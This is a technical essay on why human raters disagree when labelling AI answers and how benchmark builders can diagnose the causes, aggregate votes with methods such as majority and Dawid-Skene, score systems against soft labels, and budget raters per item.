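An agreement figure shows how often raters differ but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions help when two raters have understood a rule differently, but not when a rater doesn't know the subject. They can also push raters with different tastes into recording the same judgment.

### Noise and signal

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreement into noise and signal. Noise is unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, caused for example by a lapse of attention or a badly worded guideline. Signal is disagreement that comes from the task itself, because raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. They recommend removing the noise and keeping the signal.

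How much rater disagreement is informative, rather than the result of mistakes, depends on the task. Anyone can observe "manifest" content, such as the number of words in a document, so a disagreement about it is almost certainly a mistake. Guidelines can define "latent pattern" content fairly well, but some reasonable disagreement remains, for example over what an unclear picture shows. Judgments of "latent projective" content, such as whether a remark is sexist, depend on the rater's own background.

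Rating a long answer can involve all of these. Counting citations involves manifest content, deciding whether a source supports a claim involves a latent pattern, and choosing the more useful of two answers is partly projective. Noise occurs even in the most subjective tasks. Two raters who disagree about which answer is more useful may want different things, or one of them may have skipped a paragraph. A team therefore has to sort individual disagreements by cause, as well as sorting the tasks.

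### Why people prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of paired chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four raters chose a winner or a tie for each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5. Raters favoured different replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

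The team studied 100 of these pairs from each collection and grouped the causes into ten categories under four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What the raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which reading of an unclear request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
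| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | How expert a reader to write for | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the system was able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and other faults in a reply | 14% | 24% |

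One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply was 356 words long and the other was 53. Some people could prefer the longer reply and others the shorter one.

Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each collection and sometimes disagreed about the causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

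Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences and not mistakes by raters. Their evidence about mistakes is weaker, because the "errors" in their list are faults in the replies, and no category covers a rater who misread something. They also coded only pairs on which raters had disagreed. Two replies nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder can usually find a difference of taste that might explain a split vote. A better test would also code pairs on which raters agreed, and check whether large differences in length are less common there. Even so, the figures are a good reason to ask raters about length and format before blaming disagreement on carelessness.

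### A procedure for sorting disagreements

The researchers had to infer the causes of disagreement after the fact. A team that can still reach its raters can test possible causes directly by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the labels still differ.

| Possible cause | Test | What to do if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Return the item to each rater, without the other's label, and ask for a new label with the evidence marked | Correct the label and keep the old one on file |
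| Unclear instructions | Ask each rater to write down the rule they applied | Rewrite the rule and relabel the items it affects |
| Missing knowledge | Give both raters the fact or source that one of them lacked | Add it to the item, or find raters who know the subject |
| Ambiguous question | Ask each rater to write out what they think the asker wanted | Write a separate question for each reading |
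| Insufficient evidence | Ask each rater what the text would have to add | Allow a "partly" label and record the gap |
| Different values or tastes | Ask each rater which quality decided the choice | Keep both votes |

Slips come first because they are easy to find and nobody wants to keep them. A team should consider taste only after ruling out the other causes, because taste can seem to explain any disagreement. An item can have several causes of disagreement, so if the labels still differ after the team has dealt with one, the team moves on to the next.

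Two people should independently sort the same sample of disagreements by cause, because Zhang and colleagues' coders often differed. A sample of 100 is enough for a rough estimate of each cause's share. If 20 of the 100 disagreements come from unclear instructions, the 95% interval for that share is about 13% to 29%.

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) examines why workers disagreed when deciding how two sentences relate, for example as cause and effect or as a contrast. The researchers examined 300 labels, from three workers on each of 100 items. Of these, 35% matched at least one other worker's label. Another 31% differed because the text was ambiguous, 15% because the worker had missed a subtle cue or struggled with a complex sentence, 11% through error and 8% because of the design of the task.

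In one item, a man lowers a window while heavy rain is falling. One worker thought he lowered it despite the rain, and another thought the two events just happened at the same time. Both readings are reasonable. The task design was also a problem, because workers had to choose a linking phrase such as "in that case", and the phrase for the right relation sometimes sounded odd in the sentence.

Ambiguity accounted for nearly half of the labels that matched nobody else's, and error for about a sixth. But Yung and colleagues counted a label as an error if they couldn't justify it, and they acknowledge that ambiguity can blur the boundary between an error and a real difference of interpretation. Asking each worker for a short reason at the time of labelling would have made the boundary clearer.

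### Pilots and written edge cases

Slips and unclear rules take the least effort to find in a pilot, in which a few raters label a small set of items. Kraus and Kroll suggest checking whether each disagreement comes from the design of the task, the labelling rules or raters' personal judgement. They also recommend practice rounds and short tasks, since tired raters make more mistakes. In their own survey, they used a control question and found that six of the 86 participants had not understood the task or were not paying attention.

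A pilot might have improved a rule used in *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026). Two raters checked each of 50 AI answers about how hazards such as floods and wildfires affect infrastructure, comparing each answer with five research abstracts. They agreed on whether the abstracts supported the type of hazard for 92% of the answers, and the location for 86%. They agreed about the timeline for only 52%, with a kappa of 0.26.

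Raters had to choose "yes" if at least one source supported the timeline in the answer, "no" if none did, and "N/A" if the answer gave no timeline. One answer predicted effects over the next 30 to 50 years. Its sources discussed effects over time but didn't give that range, so the label is "yes" on a loose reading of the rule and "no" on a strict one. Both human raters chose "yes". Of the two judge models, Qwen chose "no", and GPT-4o chose "N/A" because the wording was vague.

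Shomee and colleagues also found that raters applied the hazard rule differently. When an answer discussed several hazards, some raters considered only the one in the question, while others accepted support for any of them.

The location rule covered an edge case by letting raters accept a match at the state level without checking the county or city. This line may not be why agreement was higher, since locations are probably easier to judge than timelines. Still, a similar line would settle the case above: "Choose yes only if a source gives the same period for the same effect, allowing for rounding. If the answer gives several periods, judge each one separately."

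*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) includes unusually detailed rater instructions for a similar task. Raters used news articles to check 560 claims from AI answers to 20 questions. One worked example is a claim that India overtook China as the most populous country as of 2021. It has three parts: India now has the largest population, China had it before, and the change had happened by 2021. Raters mark the claim as refuted if the articles put the change in 2022, and the evidence as insufficient if the articles give no date. The instructions also rank the labels, so a claim with one refuted part and one disputed part counts as refuted.

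The researchers screened six candidates with a test of 42 claims and hired four. They gave detailed feedback after the test and again after the first batch of work. These precautions are sensible, but the study did not compare raters who received them with raters who did not.

A small pilot can miss problems with rare labels. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked notes that AI agents had saved about earlier conversations. They decided in advance that all four of their labels must occur in a pilot of 12 notes and 102 judgements, but the pilot did not meet this requirement. "Contradicted" turned out to make up only 0.7% of judgements, so a pilot of that size had a 49% chance of containing none. It would have needed about 420 judgements for a 95% chance of at least one. Adding a few items that clearly deserve the rare label takes much less work.

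### Clarifying the question

When a question could mean two things, raters can't use a labelling rule to determine which one the asker meant. If the asker is available, the team should ask them. Otherwise it can write a separate question for each meaning, as AmbigQA's workers did, or describe the person who is asking.

The evidence that adding missing context reduces disagreement is mostly indirect. Unclear requests were a factor in about a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues coded. Yung and colleagues' workers saw only a sentence or two on either side of each pair, and some disagreed because they imagined different contexts. Physicians judging health conversations disagreed about twice as often when context was missing. But conversations that lack context may be difficult for other reasons too, so adding it might not halve the disagreement.

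Metropolitansky and Larson avoided the problem by dropping questions that asked for opinions or made no sense without more context, such as what assistance "the affected communities" had received. This is reasonable when testing whether an AI system's claims have support. But real queries are often unclear, so a benchmark of how systems handle them should keep each original question and store the clarified versions beside it.

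### Splitting a long answer into claims

When raters give a whole answer one score, each decides how much a fault should count. Splitting the answer into claims gives them all the same small questions to answer. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 120 summaries, most around 200 words long, of science fiction stories and biomedical papers.

Three raters scored each whole summary for faithfulness to its source. Three raters also marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses. With clause marking, the average standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of papers. It fell only from 11.7 to 9.3 for another set of paper summaries, which included some by systems that the researchers had prevented from copying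 long phrases. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

The result for the papers is more reliable because the team collected both kinds of rating itself. For the stories, it reused whole-summary scores from an earlier study.

A smaller spread doesn't prove that the raters agreed about the clauses, however. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and two raters each reject three. Both give it 85%, even if they rejected entirely different clauses. If raters rejected 15% of clauses at random, the standard deviation of their scores would be about

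√(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 0.08

or 8 points, which is close to the figures in the study. Averaging many small judgements reduces the spread whether or not the raters agree.

Another experiment by Krishna and colleagues gives better evidence. They planted errors in 50 clauses of human-written summaries and left 50 others unchanged. Raters classified 93% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. This suggests that people can agree about individual clauses, at least when the errors are definite. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source did not help; with automatic highlights, accuracy was 92% and kappa was 0.64. Krishna and colleagues advise raters to read the whole source because relying on highlights could bias them.

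Checking every clause is slow, because raters take a median of 41 seconds per clause without highlights. Checking a random half of the clauses mostly preserved the ranking of summaries (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full check) but increased the spread between raters by 30% to 40%.

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide an unsupported link between them. Liu and Zhao give the example of a note that a user moved to Boston because of a new job. The history might support both the move and the job without showing that the job caused the move. In their tests, a language model caught only 16.5% of unsupported links when it checked facts separately, compared with 60.8% when it judged the whole statement. Human raters might do better, but the list of claims should still include links such as "because" and "after which" as points to check. Raters should also judge omissions separately,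 since a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what the answer left out.

### Asking raters to report doubt

In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, raters had to choose a label for every claim but could also mark themselves as uncertain, and the instructions told them they would not be penalized for doing so. Krippendorff's alpha across the five raters, one of whom was an author, was 0.49 overall. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which no rater marked uncertainty and 0.38 for the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson also point to AmbiFC, another benchmark of claims and evidence, where alpha was 0.55 on items labelled with certainty and 0.21 on the others.

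These flags show where to look for the causes of disagreement, though they don't reduce it by themselves. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disputed claims, they found that some raters had made mistakes and others had interpreted the claim or the evidence in different but reasonable ways. A note explaining the doubt helps to distinguish mistakes from reasonable differences in interpretation.

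If five raters had each flagged only 11% of claims, independently of one another, 44% of claims would have received at least one flag. A team with little time could start with claims that two or more raters flagged.

Raters who have no way to report doubt may use an ordinary label for it. Two of Yung and colleagues' workers often chose "no relation" when a pair of sentences was hard to interpret. In question answering, raters could easily use "no answer" the same way, and the label would then mean either that the passage lacks the answer or that the rater gave up. Letting raters skip hard items would reveal doubt, but crowd workers might skip items just to save time. Letting them flag doubt alongside a label avoids this problem because they still have to label every item.

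Raters can also disagree when none of them feels unsure. Someone who knows of only one Clay Matthews will confidently answer a question about him, so a team should also review some disagreements that no rater flagged.

### Computing the label from simple questions

A label such as "insufficient evidence" combines several decisions, and two raters who disagree on only one of them can choose different labels. In Liu and Zhao's scheme, which they call "Primitives, never labels", raters answer a separate question about each decision, and the label is calculated from their answers.

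It works as follows:

1. Split the statement into everything that must be true for the whole to be true. For the Boston note, this means the move, the job and the causal link.
2. Before looking at any evidence, decide whether the point is definite enough to be true or false. If it isn't, choose a reason from a list. Every reason on the list concerns the wording of the point, not the evidence.
3. Read the evidence and decide whether any part of it establishes the point. If so, list the smallest set of passages that does.
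4. Decide whether any part of the evidence establishes the opposite, and list those passages. The evidence must concern the same person, event and time. A later change is an update, not a contradiction.
5. Look up the label in the table below.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The point is definite, and the evidence establishes it but not its opposite |
| Contradicted | The point is definite, and the evidence establishes only its opposite |
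| Insufficient evidence | The point is definite, but the evidence settles it neither way |
| Ambiguous | The point is not definite, or the evidence establishes both it and its opposite |

Asking separately whether the evidence supports a point and whether it contradicts it keeps annotators from treating a lack of evidence as a "no". If two annotators give different answers, an adjudicator sees both sets without knowing whose they are, and answers the simple questions again instead of picking a label. The points are then combined into one verdict in a fixed order. For example, one contradicted point makes the whole statement contradicted, and the statement counts as supported only if every point is supported.

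Liu and Zhao also reworded their instructions to see how much the answers would change. Stability was 0.69 to 0.78 when annotators chose a label directly and 0.81 to 0.91 when they answered the simple questions. This comparison favours the scheme, because the higher figures are for single questions, while the label depends on several. If the figures are shares of unchanged answers, and the answers to three questions each stayed the same 91% of the time independently, all three would stay the same only 75% of the time. The real drop in stability is probably smaller, because contradictions were very rare and the answer to the question about them would seldom change.

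The annotators were also language models. Human reviewers agreed with the final labels on 96.0% of a sample, which supports the labels but doesn't show that the scheme makes human raters more consistent. The scheme's clearest advantage is that it shows which decision caused a disagreement. If two raters differ on whether a claim is definite, the claim needs to be clearer, but if they differ on whether the evidence establishes it, they need to compare the passages they listed.

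### When higher agreement is misleading

Each of these remedies can raise agreement without improving the labels.

Seeing the first rater's answer may pull a second rater's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. NIST's assessors matched GPT-4o's support labels 72% of the time when they saw the labels first and 56% when they did not, though the two conditions used different queries. A team can measure anchoring by showing the second rater the first answer on only a random half of the items. With about 140 items in each half, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one among NIST's assessors. It can also show the second rater a few deliberately wrong answers and count how many are accepted.

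During discussion, a rater may give way because a colleague is senior or persistent, or just to finish the meeting. Raters should record a private label before the discussion and another after it, with a reason for any change. If raters almost always adopt one person's labels and give no new reason, they have probably deferred to that person.

A stronger check is to measure agreement on held-out items, which nobody discussed while revising the rules. Asai and Choi's annotators passed a similar test, as their agreement on why questions had no answer stayed high on new samples. New raters who have only the written instructions should also label the held-out items, to show whether the original group relies on habits it never wrote down. If neither group agrees more than raters using the old instructions, the discussion settled particular items without giving raters a general rule.

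Even fresh raters can't reveal a rule that is clear but measures the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll describe a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree, and succeeded. But their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of viewers' comic clips, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

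To detect this, a team needs people who have never seen the rules, preferably the intended users. It can show them pairs of answers that received the same score and ask whether one is clearly better. If they often agree on which one is better, the rules have left out something that matters to them. Kraus and Kroll advise against defining vague concepts exhaustively and suggest relying partly on raters' ordinary understanding of words such as "violent". This will lower agreement, but the labels will be closer to what people mean by those words.

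### Sorting the zombie question

The reference answer that Rosenthal and colleagues stored for "what is the story of call of duty zombie" received three different verdicts: acceptable, incomplete, and "no answer". The procedure would separate several causes of this disagreement.

Rereading the passage would probably not change the ratings, since all three raters can cite sentences that support their view. Asking each rater what rule they applied would help more. The rater who accepts the reference may require only a useful answer, while the one who calls it incomplete may require every detail in the passage. A written rule could help these two raters agree.

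The rater who chose "no answer" knows that Zombies is a separate mode with its own plot. The team should tell the other two this and ask all three to write out the question as they understand it. They would probably write two versions of the question, one asking what happens in *Black Ops III* as a whole and the other asking what happens in its Zombies mode.

The raters may still differ on how much of a story is enough. The team can replace that judgement with three simple questions. If a rater says "yes" to all three, the passage answers the question fully. If the rater says "yes" to one or two, it answers the question partially, and if the rater says "yes" to none, it doesn't answer the question.

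| Does the passage give... | Whole game | Zombies mode |
|---|---|---|
| the main characters? | Yes | No |
| the setting? | Yes | No |
| any event in the plot? | No | No |
| Resulting label | Partly answered | Not answered |

A rater who missed the note about the separate plot might think the Zombies mode is also set in 2065, which would change its label to "partly answered". The team would see which answer differed and could correct it. Another rater might count the upheaval caused by climate change as an event. The label for the game as a whole would then be "fully answered", which few players would accept. This would suggest that the rule for events needs an edge case, or that counting three items is too crude a test of a story.

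New raters could then label both rewritten questions using only the written rules. If they agree, the team can store a label for each question. Raters would still disagree about the original query, because only the person who typed it knows which story they wanted.

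## Scoring systems when raters still disagree

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, each with a passage. Raters agree about 80 of them, and two systems, A and B, each get 72 of those 80 right. Raters disagree about the other 20, where 40% of all possible raters would find an answer in the passage and 60% would not. System A answers all 20, and its answers satisfy every rater who thinks the passage contains an answer. System B abstains on all 20.

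The table gives the scores out of 100 that each system can expect if five random raters vote on each question.

| Scoring rule | System A | System B | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer is required if at least two of five raters find one | 85.3 | 78.7 | One right label, and two votes are enough to establish an answer |
| Majority label | 78.3 | 85.7 | One right label, which most raters see |
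| Dawid and Skene's method, if all raters are equally reliable | 78.3 | 85.7 | One right label, from which raters depart by mistake |
| Credit equal to the share of raters who agree | 80.0 | 84.0 | No single right label, only more and less common ones |
| Full credit for any label that at least one rater chose | 90.4 | 91.8 | Several labels can be right |
| Contested questions removed | 90.0 | 90.0 | One right label for each question that remains |

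System A leads by 6.5 points under the two-of-five rule and trails by 7.3 under the majority rule, although the questions, answers and votes are the same.

### One right label, hidden by mistakes

Kraus and Kroll point out that majority voting, settling labels by discussion and dropping hard items all assume that each item has one true label, which disagreement obscures. This is reasonable when raters disagree only through carelessness. If five raters are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time. But on a contested question, the majority label shows only which view is more common.

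Majority voting also gives every rater the same weight. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's reliability without knowing the right labels. It works as follows for questions that are either answerable or not:

1. Start with the vote shares. If three of five raters say "answerable", treat the question as 60% likely to be answerable.
2. Average these probabilities over all the questions to estimate how common each label is.
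3. Estimate how often each rater says "answerable" when the question is answerable, and how often when it isn't. A question with a 60% probability counts as 0.6 of an answerable question and 0.4 of an unanswerable one.
4. Recalculate the probabilities for each question. For each possible label, multiply its overall frequency by the chance that each rater would have voted as they did if that label were right. Then scale the results to add up to 100%.
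5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing, and store the more likely label.

Suppose half the questions are answerable. Two lenient raters each say "answerable" for 90% of the answerable questions and 40% of the unanswerable ones. A strict rater also says "answerable" for 90% of the answerable questions, but for only 5% of the unanswerable ones. If the lenient raters vote "answerable" and the strict one votes "no answer", step 4 gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0405 for "answerable" and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076 for "no answer". The question is therefore only 35% likely to be answerable, so the method labels it "no answer" even though most raters voted "answerable".

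This helps when some crowd workers are careless or lenient and each has labelled many questions. It would hardly help with the HealthBench physicians, who differed little in strictness.

The method can also be far too confident about a contested question. Suppose both labels are equally common and every rater mislabels 5% of the questions in each category. If two raters choose "answerable" and three choose "no answer", the method gives "no answer" a 95% probability. If 100 raters split 40 to 60, that probability rises to practically 100%, because the method treats all 40 dissenting votes as mistakes.

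It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judge models on items with 100 human labels each and found that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes. People may be less alike than language models, but several raters who have heard of only one Clay Matthews will all miss the same reading of a question about him.

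### Scoring a forecast of the vote

A soft label stores the share of raters who chose each label, here 40% "answerable" and 60% "no answer". The simplest scoring rule gives a system credit equal to the share of raters who agree with it. But this rule gives a system no reason to express doubt, because it scores highest by putting all its confidence in the more popular label.

A proper scoring rule avoids this, because a system gets its best expected score by giving its true estimate of the shares. One such rule is the Brier score, which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) adapts to soft labels:

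BS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σ꜀ (*ŷ*ᵢ꜀ − *q*ᵢ꜀)²

Here *N* is the number of items, *ŷ*ᵢ꜀ is the share that the system predicts for label *c* on item *i*, and *q*ᵢ꜀ is the share of raters who chose it. Lower scores are better. If A's decision to answer counts as a forecast of 100% "answerable", its penalty on a contested question is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72. B's penalty is 0.32, and a system that predicted the 40–60 split would have a penalty of 0.

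These figures use the true shares. With only five votes, the observed share varies by chance, which adds 0.096 to the average penalty of every forecast. This doesn't favour any system, so the Brier score suits benchmarks with few votes per question.

Cross-entropy, another proper rule, penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. A system that gives a label zero probability gets an infinite penalty if even one rater chose it. Learning with Disagreements, a recurring contest in predicting labels on which raters disagree, used cross-entropy in earlier editions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers replaced it in the 2025 edition because earlier work had found that it behaved counterintuitively.

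For plain categories, they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. For rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far apart the ratings are, so predicting a 4 when raters chose 5 gives a smaller error than predicting a 1.

Manhattan distance is easy to understand, but it isn't a proper scoring rule when there are few raters. If 10% of all raters would find an answer, a panel of five will usually include none of them. A system then gets the lowest expected distance by predicting 0%, not 10%. Developers adapt to the measure. One team in the contest trained its system to minimise this distance directly and tied for first place on the irony data.

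*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out another problem with distance measures. A system that predicts about 50% for everything scores well on contested items, because raters split almost evenly on them. The paper therefore also checks whether a system can tell contested items from clear ones and whether its probabilities match the votes.

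Applying these methods to long answers takes an extra step, because a system writes a paragraph rather than a percentage. Researchers can ask the system what share of readers would say that the passage answers the question. This tests whether it can recognise a contested question, but its reply still needs a separate score. Counting how often the system abstains over repeated runs would be a poor substitute for asking it, since this would reward a system for answering at random 40% of the time.

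### Accepting several labels or removing the question

Giving full credit for any defensible label makes sense when a question has several good readings, but it is hard to decide which labels are defensible. If one vote out of five is enough and each rater has a 5% error rate, about 23% of clear questions would have a wrong label that earned full credit. Requiring two votes reduces this to 2%, but a view that 40% of raters hold would then fail to qualify about a third of the time. Raters can also mark every label they find defensible, so that nobody has to infer defensibility from vote totals.

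Removing contested questions makes the remaining labels more reliable but also makes the benchmark easier. A and B then get the same score, because the only questions on which they behave differently have been removed. A few contested questions also stay in the benchmark with labels that look certain, since five raters will be unanimous on about 9% of questions with a 40–60 split, nearly always for "no answer".

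### When a decision needs one answer

A reasonable objection to keeping divided labels is that someone eventually has to decide. A search tool must either show an answer or abstain, and a company choosing between A and B can buy only one. Kraus and Kroll accept that researchers sometimes need a single reference text even when they expect disagreement.

A team can make such a decision from the stored votes, without treating the minority as wrong. Suppose the earlier penalty of *c* points for a wrong answer is deducted for each reader who finds an answer unacceptable. Answering the contested questions then raises a system's score only if *c* is below two thirds, so A suits a low-stakes search tool and B suits questions about drug doses. The two-of-five and majority rules also favour one kind of system over the other, but a user who sees only the final score can't tell that anyone made this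 choice.

The benchmark should therefore report that both systems got 90% of the clear questions right, and that A answered all 20 contested questions while B answered none. It should also give the votes on those 20 questions and each system's total under the rule chosen for the intended use, and note that another common rule reverses the ranking. There is no basis for naming an overall winner without specifying a use.

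### Evidence that the votes are worth keeping

Some of the best evidence comes from natural language inference, a task much like judging support. Raters read a short text and decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing collections. From two of these, SNLI and MNLI, they took only items on which exactly three of the five original raters had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

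Five votes can make a real split look the same as an item with a clear answer. Three of the original five raters said that a person gliding with a huge parachute was falling to safety, and two chose "neither". The 100 new raters split 50–50, so the disagreement was real. The original raters also voted three to two that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither", so the original majority was wrong.

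Unanimous votes can be misleading too. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original raters had agreed. The average entropy, a measure of disagreement that is zero when everyone agrees, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items with divided votes.

The researchers expected raters to disagree, so they couldn't use agreement to check the quality of the work. Instead, they mixed in items on which over 95% of earlier raters had agreed, and blocked workers who got more than a quarter of those items wrong.

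A separate group of raters then gave 100 labels to each of 200 items per collection. The vote shares in the two groups were very close, with an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the majority labels differed on 14% of the MNLI items. When votes are split almost evenly, a small change in the shares can change the majority label, so in this data the shares are more reproducible than the majority label.

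The language models of 2020 matched the majority label about 90% of the time on the items where raters agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least. Overall accuracy therefore combined nearly solved items with items that had no stable label. The models also poorly predicted the share of raters who chose each label. On MNLI, giving all three labels equal probability scored better than any of the nine models, so a benchmark should always publish the score of this kind of simple baseline.

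The results of the 2025 contest are a reason to record who cast each vote. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for data on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. The three systems that best predicted vote shares first predicted each rater's vote and then combined these predictions. Leonardelli and colleagues caution that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well these systems would predict the votes of new raters.

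Keeping each rater's vote can also help when the goal is a single label. Yung and colleagues trained models to recognise how two sentences relate. With five broad categories, a model trained on majority labels picked the majority label 58% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on vote shares and 70% for one that predicted each worker's vote. With 17 finer categories, the figures were 44%, 47% and 40%. Yung and colleagues suggest that predicting individual votes stopped helping on these harder choices partly because workers were inconsistent on hard cases.

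### More questions or more raters

With a fixed budget, every extra vote on one question means one vote fewer on another. For an average score based on *B* votes in total, with *K* votes per question, the variance is roughly

(*K* × variance between questions + variance between votes on the same question) / *B*

Raising *K* therefore makes the average less precise. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the budget is 1,000 votes, the standard error is 2.2 points with one vote per question, 3.9 with five and 5.2 with ten. The formula assumes that no rater is consistently strict or lenient.

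Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, and three of them rated each document, producing nearly 140,000 ratings. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller studies from this data and counted how often one study kept the order of every pair of systems that another had found significantly different. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

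English–German rankings were also about twice as stable when the same rater judged every system's version of a document as when versions were assigned without that restriction. If one rater judges every version, a strict rater affects all the systems equally. Evaluations of long answers could benefit in the same way, though Riley and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less expert raters.

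Studies that measure how well a system matches the whole spread of opinion support using more raters, because a single vote can't show a 40–60 split. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) compares two simulated systems, using a method from *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023). One system gives responses that follow the same pattern as the raters', and the other is a slightly distorted copy. When the score was the distance from the raters' average, separating the two systems reliably took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. When the score was the number of items on which each system came closer, adding items worked better than adding raters.

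Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran similar simulations, fitted to real data, for unordered labels. The table below gives the smallest budget that detected the difference between the systems at the 5% significance level, and the number of votes per item that worked best, when 30% of the weaker system's response pattern was noise.

| Data | Accuracy against the majority label | Manhattan distance from the vote shares |
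|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 votes, 1 per item | 1,000 votes, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 votes, 1 per item | 500 votes, 80 per item |
| Offensive language, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 votes, 2 per item | 1,000 votes, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 votes, 1 per item | 250 votes, 40 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 votes, 100 per item | 250 votes, 240 per item |

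Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend in *Building better AI benchmarks* using more items to measure accuracy against a majority, and often more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 votes can be enough with the right balance of items and raters.

The advice on accuracy fits the translation results. The figures for Manhattan distance are harder to apply, because 1,000 votes at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 votes at 240 per item cover a single tweet. No benchmark that small could represent what users ask. In the same study, the confidence intervals for Manhattan distance on the real datasets were narrowest with one to eight votes per item, which favors fewer votes per item. The simulations also compare an ideal system with a very noisy one, while two competing products may differ much less.

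A team building a benchmark of long answers can compromise by collecting three votes on every question and seven more on those where the first three differ. In the example with systems A and B, this would take about 400 votes instead of the 1,000 needed for ten per question. All three raters would agree on 28% of the contested questions, so the team should also collect extra votes on a random sample of unanimous questions to estimate how many contested questions it missed.

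### An interval for the difference between systems

The bootstrap described earlier for agreement figures can also give an interval for the difference between two systems. But if it resamples only the questions, it treats the raters' labels as fixed, and a new panel might label some questions differently. When every rater has judged every question, a team can resample both:

1. Draw as many questions as the benchmark has, at random and with repeats.
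2. Separately draw as many raters as the panel has, also with repeats.
3. Build a new table of votes from the chosen questions and raters. A rater drawn twice gets two votes on every question.
4. Apply the scoring rule to this table, score both systems on it, and record A's score minus B's.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

In most projects, each rater labels only some of the questions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for the common case in which a group of raters labels a batch of questions. The method draws batches first, then questions within each batch, and then raters from the group that labelled that batch.

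A simpler method draws votes separately for each item, but it doesn't account for raters who are lenient throughout, so the results look more certain than they are. For 5,000 votes on chatbot safety, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the researchers resampled whole raters and 0.019 when they drew votes by item. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the systems were equally good.) For toxic comments labelled in batches, resampling whole raters raised the number of votes needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

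Resampling is less reliable when a small panel uses a strict voting rule. If only one of five raters found an answer, the two-of-five rule gives "no answer", but that rater will appear at least twice in 26% of the resamples, which changes the label. The team should compare the average difference across resamples with the original difference, and add raters if the two are far apart.

If new raters vote on each question and A and B are both right on the same 72 clear questions, the intervals for the gap between them can be estimated directly. A leads by 6.5 points under the two-of-five rule (95% interval from 2 points behind to 15 ahead), and B leads by 7.3 points under the majority rule (95% interval from 1 point behind to 16 ahead). With 100 questions, neither lead is statistically significant.

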